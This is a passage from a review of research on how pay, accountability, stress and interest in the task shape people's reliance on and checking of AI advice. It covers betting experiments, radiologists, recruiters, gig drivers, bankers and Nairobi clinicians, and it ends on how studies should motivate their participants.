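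Almog's experiment improves on most laboratory studies of accountability because the evaluation could affect whether people got more work. For the same reason, it doesn't isolate embarrassment. Workers may have been comfortable using AI but expected to lose the contract for it. The findings from Reif and Acar suggest that this expectation would often be reasonable, even if this evaluator had different instructions.

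Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* reports that research by Reif and colleagues suggests the penalty can also lead employees to hide their AI use. An employee who does this still benefits from good advice, but nobody else knows which parts of her work to check for the AI's mistakes. If researchers measure reliance by asking employees or looking at declared use, evaluation will appear to reduce reliance when it may only have made employees less honest about it.

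### Combining social stress with money

Being evaluated is also stressful, and stress might change how people use an aid even when nobody asks how they used it. McGuire and Bernkopf varied this kind of stress as well as money in their experiment with a reliable and an unreliable AI partner. They induced stress with the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard procedure in which people give a presentation and do mental arithmetic, knowing that others will evaluate them.

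Money affected reliance on the reliable partner more than stress did, but this does not establish that money matters more than evaluation in general, because a larger payment or a harsher audience could change the result. The stress test also evaluates people's speaking and arithmetic, so participants had no need to prepare a defence of their decisions about the AI. The test can show how the stress of being judged affects reliance, but it does not give participants the incentive to check the AI that accountability is supposed to provide.

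McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that people who were slow to reject the reliable partner's advice, especially under stress and with money at stake, were thinking more deliberately. These people might also have been hesitating, or finding it harder to remember the pattern after a stressful experience. Response times alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

A related study plan, *The Effect of Stress on Reliance Decisions*, offers a way to test whether stressed people are slow because they are being careful or because stress makes it harder to think. It compares an aid that is as reliable as people expect with one that is less reliable, and examines how well people under stress use feedback when deciding whether to rely on the aid. If they are being careful, they should notice the worse aid's failings at least as quickly as everyone else. If stress merely makes it harder to think,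 they would probably keep following its advice for longer.

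## Does it matter whether users care about the task for its own sake?

Bonuses and interviews give people reasons to get an answer right even if they don't care about the answer itself. Outside experiments, people often consult an AI system because they want to know something or because they enjoy the work it helps them with. Researchers have seldom measured how these motives affect reliance, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

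### Betting on an AI's answers

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that used money to measure how trust changes after an AI system makes mistakes. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and learned whether they had won or lost. The researchers chose bets over ratings of confidence because they wanted people to think hard, and because what people report differs from what they do.

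The AI was normally right about 70% of the time. Its confidence ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Someone who learned to call an answer right whenever the confidence was above 45% would have judged about 91% of answers correctly. The 39 people in the control group judged 89% correctly.

Another 30 people saw ten ordinary questions, then five wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. Their bets averaged about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and 78% of their judgements were correct. The researchers compared each person's bets before and after the errors and estimated a fall of 1.4 cents. Five right answers given with very low confidence did slightly less harm. People who saw them went on to earn 4.2 cents a question, compared with 4.0 cents after the confident errors and 5.2 cents in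 the control group.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors and reported how people did later on.

| Confidently wrong answers | Earnings from question 19 on | Average bet, last 20 questions | Correct judgements, last 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 207 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 188 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 193 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
| 5 | 158 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% |
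| 7 | 147 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% |
| 9 | 118 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% |

These figures suggest that five errors harmed people's judgement less than the drop from 89% to 78% implies. The 78% probably includes the five misleading questions, which anyone who believed the confidence score would get wrong. Someone who got those five wrong and 88% of the next 45 right would score 79% over all 50. By the end, people who had seen five errors judged almost as well as the control group but still bet 1.5 cents less. Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so the smaller differences between rows may be due to chance.

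### What does a bet measure?

Dhuliawala and colleagues use the size of the bet as a stand-in for trust. But participants bet on their own judgement of the AI's answer, so someone who was certain it was wrong could bet ten cents on that. A high bet therefore shows confidence in one's own judgement, and may reflect distrust of the answer.

Bets also depend on attitude to risk. Participants won or lost the amount they bet. If someone bets b cents on a judgement that has a probability p of being correct, her average gain is

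b × p − b × (1 − p) = b(2p − 1)

This grows with b whenever p is above one half, and p should never be below one half, because she can always choose the more likely judgement. If she cared only about her average winnings, she would bet the full ten cents whether she was 60% or 90% sure, so we couldn't tell from her bets how sure she was.

Since the bets averaged well under ten cents, participants probably either disliked losing or treated the bet as a rating of confidence. For someone who minds losing a cent twice as much as she enjoys winning one, betting is worthwhile only when she is more than two-thirds sure of winning. At 60% she would bet nothing, while someone with the same opinion of the AI who weighed wins and losses equally would bet ten cents.

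Random assignment should have spread cautious and bold people fairly evenly across the groups, but losing money on the AI's errors may have made people warier of gambling as well as of the AI. Someone who bet 7 cents on each of the five misleading answers lost 35 cents. Wariness of gambling would explain why bets stayed low after people's judgement had mostly recovered, but lingering distrust of the AI would explain it equally well. Researchers could test these explanations by having some participants watch the five errors without betting on them.

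### Questions that nobody wanted answered

Dhuliawala and colleagues first tried real questions from two public collections, but participants looked up the answers to win more money, which the researchers regarded as misconduct. The researchers then switched to fictional questions, which ChatGPT wrote to seem answerable but lack a key piece of information. Each question had two plausible answers, one of which counted as correct.

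The fictional questions stopped the cheating but also kept participants from checking answers. In ordinary life, someone who looks up an AI's answer before acting on it is using the AI well. The cheating suggests that even a few cents can lead people to check an answer when checking is easy, though without an unpaid group we can't tell how many would have checked anyway, out of curiosity.

Nobody could be curious about the new questions, because they had no real answers. The researchers acknowledge that people normally use an information system because they want information, and that the experiment replaced that goal with money. They also warn that participants knew they were being observed, which changes behaviour. The pace was also unusually fast, at about seven seconds a question. People who use a search engine only when they need to know something have time between uses for their annoyance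 at a bad answer to fade.

### Do rewards weaken interest?

To support their warning about money, the researchers cite a review of a long-standing concern in psychology that people who are rewarded for an activity they enjoy may start doing it for the reward and lose interest when the reward stops. In a typical experiment, psychologists reward some people for working on puzzles, then leave everyone alone with the puzzles and other things to do. They treat the time people then spend on the puzzles as a sign of intrinsic motivation, and call this the free-choice measure.

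*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies and found that rewards reduced intrinsic motivation. Free-choice persistence fell by 0.40 standard deviations when the reward was for taking part, 0.36 when it was for finishing the task, and 0.28 when it was for doing well. At 0.40, the average rewarded person persisted less than about 66% of unrewarded people. Self-reported interest fell much less, by 0.15 for rewards for taking part and 0.17 for rewards for finishing. Positive feedback increased free-choice persistence.

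If these averages apply to studies of trust, flat pay is not a neutral baseline. Participants on flat pay are paid for taking part or for finishing, and those rewards had the largest average effects. An experiment that compares flat pay with performance pay may therefore be comparing two groups that have both lost interest. Only an unpaid group could show how interested participants would have been without pay.

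Other psychologists disputed that the harm was general. Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, defended their earlier analysis of about 100 studies, in which rewards did harm only under narrow, easily avoided conditions. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, again concluded that rewards are not harmful in general, and found that rewards increase free-choice motivation on tasks people find uninteresting. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, replied that Cameron had found no problems in their own analysis, and that her group's new analysis seemed to repeat the errors of its predecessors.

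Part of the disagreement may come from which tasks are averaged together. Suppose rewards lower motivation by 0.4 on interesting tasks and raise it by 0.3 on dull ones. A review with equal numbers of each would find an average effect of −0.05 and might wrongly conclude that rewards have little effect on either kind.

Many experiments on automated aids use tasks that few people would do for fun, such as labelling distorted photographs or checking emissions figures. People have little interest in these tasks, so pay can't reduce it much. The free-choice measure also records what people do after the reward ends, whereas most of these experiments measure reliance while the reward is still on offer. The research on rewards therefore gives only limited support to the warning about the betting experiment. The participants in that experiment had no interest in the answers that money could have weakened,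 so it is hard to generalise from them to people who want to know something.

### Interest and incentives together

Even if pay reduces people's interest in a task, they may still perform better when paid. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined 183 samples, totaling 212,468 people, from schools, workplaces and sport or other physical activity. Intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at 0.26. The correlation was 0.27 in samples without incentives and 0.36 in samples with them, so more interested people still tended to perform better when they were also working for a reward.

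The correlation between interest and performance was weaker when the incentive depended directly on performance, such as a bonus for each result (0.30), than when the link was indirect, as with a salary that hardly varies with results (0.45). Cerasoli and colleagues suggest that a direct incentive crowds out interest as a reason for working well. However, the figure for indirect incentives comes from only eight samples, and the true correlation appears to vary a great deal between settings.

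They also compared how well interest and incentives predict the quality and quantity of work. The table shows how many standard deviations performance rises when one motive increases by one standard deviation and the other stays constant.

| | Intrinsic motivation | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of work | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Quantity of work | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Spotting an AI's mistakes is closer to quality than to quantity, so these figures suggest that interest in the task would improve checking more than a bonus would. This is an inference, because the review measured performance in general, not reliance on an aid. The review also took the effect of financial incentives from a separate meta-analysis, and its figures for intrinsic motivation are correlations, which may partly reflect people enjoying tasks they are already good at. Bonuses may still help on some tasks, despite the 0.06 figure.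 In the maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

Cerasoli and colleagues say their findings on the older dispute mostly agree with those of Deci, Koestner and Ryan. Whether people received an incentive had almost no correlation with their average intrinsic motivation (0.06). But motivation was much higher in studies with indirect incentives than in studies with direct ones (a correlation of 0.78).

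That second correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it compares only 13 studies, which differed in many other ways. Indirect incentives were far more common in field studies than in laboratory studies, and average motivation was also higher in the field. People who chose their job or course may care about it more than people who signed up for an experiment, regardless of how they are paid.

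### Incentives to use an automated system

Barr's (2023) master's thesis, *Differences in effectiveness of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, applied this distinction to automation. Participants carried out a simulated hostage rescue in which they could use an automated system, with incentives that targeted either extrinsic or intrinsic motivation. Barr recorded how often they used the system and gave them questionnaires about their motivation and their acceptance of the system. Barr expected the incentives that targeted intrinsic motivation to encourage use more.

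The design treats more frequent use as greater acceptance. This measure suits a designer who wants people to adopt a system, but it is less suited to judging whether they rely on it appropriately. An incentive that makes the system enjoyable to operate could also increase its use without changing anyone's opinion of its accuracy.

Miller turned a laboratory experiment into a game to keep participants engaged, and some of them set up a leaderboard outside the laboratory. Once it had a handful of names on it, people began asking to repeat the experiment without pay so that they could move up. Miller uses this anecdote to argue that losing points in a game is a real, if small, risk, and is therefore enough for studying trust at low stakes.

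These people were not working for money, but they may not have been interested in the task either. A place on a leaderboard is an outcome separate from the activity, so by Ryan and Deci's definition, wanting one is an extrinsic motive. The requests began after the leaderboard had names to beat, which suggests rivalry, though some people may have enjoyed the game and used the leaderboard as an excuse to play again. The free-choice measure would count all of them as intrinsically motivated, because they chose to continue without a reward.

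Whether players are motivated by interest or rivalry could affect how they rely on the aid. A player who wants to overtake the leader may gamble on rejecting good advice, as people competing for a prize might, while one who enjoys working out the answers has no special reason to want a different answer from everyone else. Researchers could give some players a public leaderboard and others a private record of their own scores, then compare who returns unpaid and how each group treats the aid's advice.

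### Does using AI change people's interest?

Interest may also result from how people use AI, though findings so far are mixed. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?*, a study of university students, cites reviews and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching increased students' motivation compared with conventional teaching. It suggests that immediate help makes learners feel more capable of success.

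Creative work may be different. *From humans to AI*, which examines why people choose AI as a creative partner, describes earlier research in which creative motivation rose among people who worked with another person but not significantly among those who worked with an AI. It also mentions the concern that prolonged reliance on AI makes people feel less challenged and less curious.

How the work is divided between the user and the AI seems to matter. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* concludes that a passive role in the early, creative part of a task can make workers less satisfied and their work worse. Writers who were already good may suffer more from being left out of that part. Unlike a student who gets a hint and still solves the problem herself, a writer who receives a finished plot loses a part of the job she may have liked best.

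These findings raise the possibility of a cycle in which people let an AI do the interesting part of their work, care less about what remains, and then check the output less carefully. But none of the findings shows that interest changes trust in AI. To test for the cycle, researchers would have to measure interest and error detection in the same people several times, because a single measurement can't show which changed first.

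### Would interested users check more?

The effort-cost model implies different predictions for someone who wants the right answer and someone who enjoys finding it. The experiments described above do not test these predictions.

The woman who labels photographs for 6p each is right 80% of the time alone, but she accepts advice that is at least 47% likely to be right. If the photographs are from her own collection, she might value a correct label at another 54p, which would raise her threshold to about 77%. She still accepts advice she believes is better than her own judgement, however much she wants the right label.

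Suppose that she has no use for the labels but enjoys the puzzle. If her enjoyment cancels the effort, her threshold is 80%. If she enjoys solving a photograph as much as receiving 1p, the threshold rises to 97%, and she will reject advice that she knows is better than her own judgement. A crossword enthusiast who refuses to look at the solutions is doing the same thing, and reasonably so, because a completed grid is worth little to her unless she completed it herself. But a radiologist who enjoys reading scans would be wrong to reject better advice, because the patient needs the right diagnosis, whoever makes it.

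People who care about a subject may also hope for a particular answer. A woman who has fallen in love with a house may accept a program's high valuation at once and search for mistakes in a low one. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), a theoretical account of how people respond to chatbots, proposes that whether a chatbot mostly flatters or challenges users may affect their trust and reasoning. If so, an interested user may be most at risk when the system tends to agree with her.

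| What the user wants | Advice worse than her own judgement | Advice better than her own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Rejects more of it as the answer matters more to her | Accepts it |
| The pleasure of solving | Rejects it | Rejects some of it |
| A particular answer | Accepts it if it is welcome | Rejects it if it is unwelcome |

The last of these patterns might not show up in average reliance. Suppose indifferent users check 60% of answers, while users with a favourite answer check 30% of welcome answers and 90% of unwelcome ones. If half of the AI's wrong answers are welcome and every check finds the error, both groups miss 40% of the errors, but the second group misses 70% of the welcome errors and only 10% of the unwelcome ones. The betting experiment could not have detected this because its questions were fictional, so participants had no reason to hope for either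 answer.

People who care about a task also tend to know more about its subject. This knowledge helps them recognise a wrong answer, but it can also make them overconfident, as with the baseball experts who neglected a good rule. A study that compares enthusiasts with other people would therefore mix the effect of caring with the effect of knowing. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting people with similar knowledge, only some of whom have a real decision that depends on the answer.

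An employer could also test the dispute over rewards by paying some staff a bonus for each AI error they catch, stopping the bonus after a few weeks, and then comparing how much they check with how much staff who never received one do. If Deci, Koestner and Ryan are right and the staff found the checking interesting at first, those who had received the bonus should end up checking less than the others. If the checking was dull from the start, the findings of Cameron, Banko and Pierce imply that those who had received the bonus should check at least as much as the others.

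## What do studies of real work show that laboratory studies miss?

At work, people can have many reasons to care about an automated aid's mistakes. A doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion may harm a patient, take the blame and damage her reputation. She also has expertise that a student lacks, uses the same aid every day, and has a queue of patients, perhaps with a target for how many to see. Laboratory experiments usually reproduce only one or two of these conditions. To find out whether the others matter, researchers have studied professionals, although many of them were not doing their own jobs during the studies.

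### How real is the work?

Experiments can recruit skilled professionals and still give them artificial tasks. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 27 German bankers to spend about ten minutes recommending whether customers should invest in personal loans, with the help of an AI system's risk ratings. The loans came from old records, so the researchers already knew which borrowers had defaulted. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of patients whom other doctors had already diagnosed. The software resembled what radiologists normally use, but nothing they wrote could affect a patient.

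In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua presented an experiment as ordinary contract work. The advertisement came from a consultancy choosing job applicants for a large organisation, and it mentioned possible further work. The 181 freelance recruiters who took the job had reason to think they were deciding who got an interview, but the applications used data from an international survey of adults' skills.

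Other researchers have studied people who used an aid for their own work. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave drivers for apps such as Uber and DoorDash a program that recommended when to work. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system in 15 Nairobi clinics, where clinicians treated their patients as usual.

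| | Participants | What they could gain or lose | Measure of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 27 bankers | €10 for each correct answer among two picked at random | How often their final recommendation matched the AI's |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 227 radiologists | For most, a fee per case; for some, a chance of $120 | How far their estimates moved towards the AI's |
| Dell'Acqua | 181 recruiters | Their hourly rate ($40 on average), up to $20 for accuracy, and perhaps more work | How often they followed the AI's recommendation |
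| Chen and colleagues | 51 drivers | Their own earnings, plus up to $40 for completing surveys | Whether they meant to keep using the program and answered the next day's survey |
| Korom and colleagues | 106 clinicians | Their patients' health and their standing among colleagues | How many visits ended with a serious alert unresolved |

### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters judged 44 applicants, the first 12 as practice, for a job that required mathematical ability. In the table, the figure for each AI is the average for recruiters who worked alone plus the estimated effect of that AI.

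| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score out of 10, counting confidence | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, because people who expect it to be right stop paying attention. The timings support the claim about attention. As the effort-cost model predicts, recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

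The evidence that they made better decisions is much weaker. They were right only about one percentage point more often than recruiters with the 85% AI, and chance alone would produce a larger difference about half the time. The difference was borderline statistically significant on the scale that also counted recruiters' confidence.

Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time were right only 74% of the time themselves. They would have matched the AI if they had accepted every recommendation, so following it blindly doesn't explain their poor results. Like the people who priced apartments in Vienna, they would have done better by relying on the advice more. Even recruiters who knew that the AI was almost never wrong rejected about 15% of its recommendations.

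Recruiters followed the 75% AI only 53% of the time yet were right 75% of the time, which is puzzling. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 72% of the time would agree with it about 61% of the time by chance, if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. If following means agreeing, the recruiters must have rejected nearly all of the AI's wrong recommendations and almost a third of its right ones, which seems unlikely. The time they spent is probably better evidence of how carefully they checked.

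Recruiters who considered themselves experienced benefited more than the others only from the worse AI. With the 75% AI, they gained about three percentage points in accuracy, while the others gained almost nothing. With the nearly perfect AI, the experienced recruiters gained 11 points and the others 17. The experiment did not assign experience at random, and these subgroups are small, but the pattern resembles that of the baseball experts who neglected a good rule.

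All the recruiters could earn the same bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether money keeps people attentive. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might.

### A bonus for radiologists

The radiologists' experiment did vary incentives. Its AI, a 2019 program called CheXpert, estimated the probability that an X-ray showed each of several conditions. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, and the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's estimates reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18% but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. It made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when the AI was uncertain.

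The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated it as independent of that judgement. If a radiologist and the AI both respond to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who noticed different things.

Some radiologists could also win $120, and more accurate estimates gave them a better chance. This incentive made no significant difference to the results, but it may have been weaker than it sounds. The researchers set it so that about 30% of participants in a pilot would have won. If the chance of winning falls in proportion to a radiologist's error score, someone with a 30% chance who reduced her error by a fifth would raise her chance to 44%. That increase is worth about $17, or 28 cents for each of 60 patients.

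Another 33 radiologists, employees of a Vietnamese hospital group, received no payment for taking part. Their probability estimates were nearly as accurate as those of the paid radiologists, but only 68% of their treatment recommendations agreed with the specialists' opinion, compared with 76% and 79% in the two paid groups. The unpaid radiologists worked in a different country and read each X-ray four times, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pay.

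In an unusually direct comparison with real work, Agarwal and colleagues also found no discernible difference in accuracy between their participants and the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients at Stanford. This suggests that participants did not become careless because no patient depended on them. But comparing accuracy does not show whether they would rely on the AI in the same way when signing a real report. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article for radiologists, mentions liability, unclear workflows and misaligned incentives among the obstacles to using AI in practice.

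### Bankers and their customers

The bankers assessed each loan before and after seeing the AI's risk rating. Their final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. Every banker could earn the same bonus, so the experiment could not show how much the money mattered.

The researchers then tested the advice on the bank's customers (137 of them, according to HEC Paris). The customers received money to invest, made a first decision about each of ten loans, saw advice and decided again. They followed the advice more when told that a banker had produced it with an AI than when told it came from an AI alone, especially for riskier loans.

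The accuracy of the advice does not explain this, because seven of the ten recommendations were right in both cases. Customers also did not follow the advice less when the researchers said it came from a banker and did not mention the AI. A separate online experiment suggested that people felt more comfortable relying on a human, but it did not suggest that they expected better advice from one. In a real bank, a customer's reliance may therefore depend on who else appears to share the responsibility, a factor that most laboratory studies of a lone user and an aid leave out.

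### Drivers planning their own shifts

Drivers had a direct interest in whether the scheduling program was right, because a bad recommendation could cost them a day's earnings. They used it for seven days within two weeks, and Chen and colleagues repeatedly told them they did not have to follow it to receive their payment. The researchers compared four ways of presenting the expected earnings, which the program calculated from other drivers' earnings.

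Drivers relied on the program more when it gave a range of possible earnings in cautious wording than when it gave a single weekly figure, but they did not report trusting it more. The estimated rate of reliance was 59% with the cautious wording and 32% with the weekly figure, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. Estimated trust was 2.8 out of 5 with the cautious wording and 3.2 with the weekly figure, a difference that could be due to chance. Drivers were also more likely to keep relying on the program after a day when they felt they had earned at least as much as it predicted, even after the researchers accounted for their stated trust.

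These results come from about 13 drivers for each version, and the measure of reliance is flawed because the study counted anyone who didn't answer the next day's survey as no longer relying on the program. A driver who was tired of surveys would therefore be counted the same as one who had rejected the schedule, and the $20 bonus for finishing may have kept others in the study. Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days.

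The study also has rare data on motivation and stated trust. Drivers who cared more about earning some minimum amount trusted the program more before they had used it, by an estimated 0.3 points on the five-point scale. The researchers found no such effect on trust during the week. Perhaps people who need the money hope more strongly that a new tool will work, and then judge it by what they earn. But the difference in initial trust came from one of several extra comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

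### Clinicians treating their own patients

The system in the Nairobi clinics, AI Consult, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to review the medical record during a visit. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could then leave their decision unchanged. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, randomly chose about half of the clinicians at each clinic to see the alerts. The system also reviewed the other clinicians' visits silently, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen.

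In the first month, showing clinicians the alerts only slightly reduced the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda reviewed the alerts and found that most were good, so clinicians were often ignoring sound advice about real patients. It then arranged for respected colleagues to coach the clinicians, tracked how each clinician responded to alerts, and told them how they ranked among their peers. Unresolved alerts then fell substantially.

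Penda introduced the coaching, the tracking and the rankings together for everyone who could see the alerts, so the study cannot show which of them worked, or whether clinicians would have improved anyway with practice. Some clinicians had also ignored alerts because the system was slow at first, or because they filled in records after the patient had left and saw the warning too late to act on it.

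Another obstacle in an earlier design tested by Penda was that alerts often arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, when changing it was uncomfortable. Penda therefore moved the alerts earlier. A clinician who changes a plan in front of a patient may appear not to know what she is doing, a risk that laboratory participants don't face because they can change an answer without anyone noticing.

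Physicians who did not know which clinicians had seen alerts then rated a sample of the records. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians with the alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Since the raters saw only the records, some of this improvement may reflect better record-keeping. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the alerts said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

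Clinicians' behavior also changed with repeated use. The share of visits in which the system's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians learned to avoid the problems it flagged. They may have become better clinicians, or they may have learned what to write to avoid a red response. An hour-long experiment would miss this change.

### Which conditions have researchers isolated?

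It is hard to change one condition in a live workplace while keeping the others the same. The table lists the conditions that a job adds to an experiment, along with the closest test of each.

| What a job adds | Closest test |
|---|---|
| Lasting reputation | Almog varied whether an evaluator could see how much remote workers relied on AI |
| Blame | Skitka and colleagues varied whether students and pilots expected to justify themselves, but without lasting consequences |
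| Workload | Sato and colleagues studied it in a laboratory |
| Expertise | Dell'Acqua compared recruiters with more and less experience, which nobody can assign at random |
| Targets for speed | Skitka and colleagues held some students accountable for their response times |
| Repeated use | Chen and colleagues and Korom and colleagues followed users over time, but had no group that used the aid only once |
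| Consequences for other people | None of these studies varied them |

The gap in the last row matters because people often expect professionals to behave differently out of concern for others. The Nairobi clinicians often ignored good alerts while treating real patients, so concern for others does not guarantee that people use an aid well. But the study had no group whose decisions affected nobody, so it can't show how much worse the clinicians would have done if they had cared less.

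### Targets that reward speed

Many employers measure output, which can make checking an aid costly. Most of the radiologists in the experiment received a fee for each case, and the researchers paid the companies that employed them between $7.50 and $13 a case. Suppose a radiologist earns $10 for a case that takes 2.8 minutes, the study's average. If there is always another case to read, an extra minute of checking costs her about $3.60. Reducing her error by a fifth would earn her 28 cents per patient from the accuracy bonus, so the extra care would pay off financially only if it took less than five seconds.

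*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a survey that points to a similar problem among software developers who use AI coding agents, which write and change code with some independence. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor the agents and handle interruptions reported more pressure to keep up, and agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. The survey cannot show that pressure causes careless approval, because difficult projects might produce both. It also relied on developers' own accounts and did not count missed errors.

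Speed targets may affect some kinds of checking more than others. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study by Gu and colleagues of 22 professional analysts who verified AI-generated analyses. The analysts first looked at what the AI had done, and considered whether the results made sense only once something looked wrong. An analyst in a hurry is likely to stop after the first step if nothing stands out, and would then miss an absurd figure produced by a plausible procedure.

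The same paper reports a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers, in which generative AI shifted people's effort from producing work to checking it and fitting it together. An employer who counts only finished work may not allow time for this. If AI cuts the writing of a report from an hour to 20 minutes but adds 20 minutes of checking, a target of three reports an hour leaves even an employee who cares about accuracy no time to check.

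None of these field studies randomly assigned a speed target, so the best evidence that such targets matter still comes from the students in the flight simulator.

### Do laboratory results hold at work?

Professionals often make the same mistakes with aids as students and online workers do, so realism does not completely change how people use them. The radiologists, the recruiters and, at first, the Nairobi clinicians gave good advice too little weight, as people in laboratories do. Inexperience with AI is not the whole explanation, since about 60% of the radiologists had used AI tools for radiology before.

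Bonuses also had similar results in both settings, making no significant difference among radiologists or among online workers who checked emissions figures or predicted speed dates. But the bonuses in both settings paid little for extra accuracy, so these results apply only to weak incentives. They don't show what a large payment or the threat of losing a job would do.

The findings disagree most clearly about accountability, which reduced errors among students but not among professional pilots. Pilots may already have felt responsible, or the difference may come from their greater knowledge of aircraft and long experience with automation. To separate these explanations, a study would need to compare new and experienced pilots, with and without accountability.

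Field studies can also produce conflicting results. Almog's remote workers followed less of the good advice they received when an evaluator could see their choices, but the Nairobi clinicians followed more of it once managers tracked how often they ignored it. This is probably because Almog's workers thought relying on AI would count against them, while the clinicians thought ignoring a red alert would. Being watched at work can therefore increase or decrease reliance, and a laboratory study that tells participants only that someone will evaluate them may not predict which.

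Laboratory results can sometimes predict field results even when the settings are quite different. In the bank experiment, people online and customers in branches both responded to a human adviser's involvement. But researchers have rarely given the same task and aid to people in a laboratory and people at work. Without such comparisons, they can usually tell that two results differ, but not whether the reason is motivation, expertise or familiarity.

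### What the laboratory does better

To measure overreliance, researchers have to know when the advice was wrong, and in studies of real work they often don't. Agarwal and colleagues judged correctness by the opinion of five specialists because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Nobody knows what the drivers would have earned on a different schedule. By contrast, when researchers planted errors in emissions figures, they knew which ones people missed.

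Random assignment is also easier in a laboratory. Dell'Acqua points out that companies do not adopt AI at random, and the quality of the AI they adopt is not random either. If companies with careful staff buy better systems, a comparison between companies will make the AI look more effective than it is. Penda showed that a workplace can randomise access to an aid, but it did not randomise the coaching and rankings, the part of its study most relevant to motivation.

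Researchers can also give laboratory participants bad advice without hurting anyone. Skitka gave 40 students six wrong instructions each, creating 240 chances to see whether they would follow one. Clinicians in Nairobi initially saw a red alert in roughly 8,000 visits. If one alert in a hundred was wrong, only about 80 visits would show how clinicians respond to bad advice, and experts would have to review all 8,000 to find them. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the system's advice actively caused harm, so their study provides little evidence of what the clinicians would have done if the system had recommended something dangerous.

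## How should a study of user trust in AI motivate its participants?

No experiment can reproduce everything that makes people care about an answer at work, so researchers must choose which motive to study and set pay and instructions to match. They seldom explain that choice. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) made decisions with an AI's help.

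| What the paper described | Papers, out of 97 |
|---|---|
| Base pay (a fixed sum for taking part) | 83 |
| A bonus | 52 |
| Both base pay and a bonus | 47 |
| How incentives may have affected the results | 12 |
| How researchers explained the incentives to participants | 5 |
| Nothing about incentives | 8 |

The review also says that 41 papers mentioned base pay without a bonus, but its totals imply 36 (83 minus 47). Another five mentioned only a bonus, so the 41 probably counts papers that mentioned either base pay or a bonus but not both.

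Most researchers gave no reason for the amounts they paid. The search ended in November 2023 and excluded studies that used only employees or students, so the counts omit recent work and most research in real workplaces.

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) found a related problem in 39 studies of AI advice from 2018 to 2021. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but 14 paid participants a flat sum, and only seven judged participants by the rule that determined their pay.

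In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a participant gains 50 cents for booking a flight that leaves on time and loses $1 for booking one that is delayed. She loses 50 cents for declining a punctual flight and gains 80 cents for declining a delayed one. Suppose the AI predicts that a flight will be on time but gives a 40% chance of delay. Booking would lose her 10 cents on average, while declining would earn her 2 cents, so she should decline. If the flight then leaves on time, a researcher who counts only correct predictions will record her sensible choice as underreliance. They therefore recommend telling participants the scoring rule and judging them by the same rule, even when the score does not affect their pay.

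### From purpose to payment

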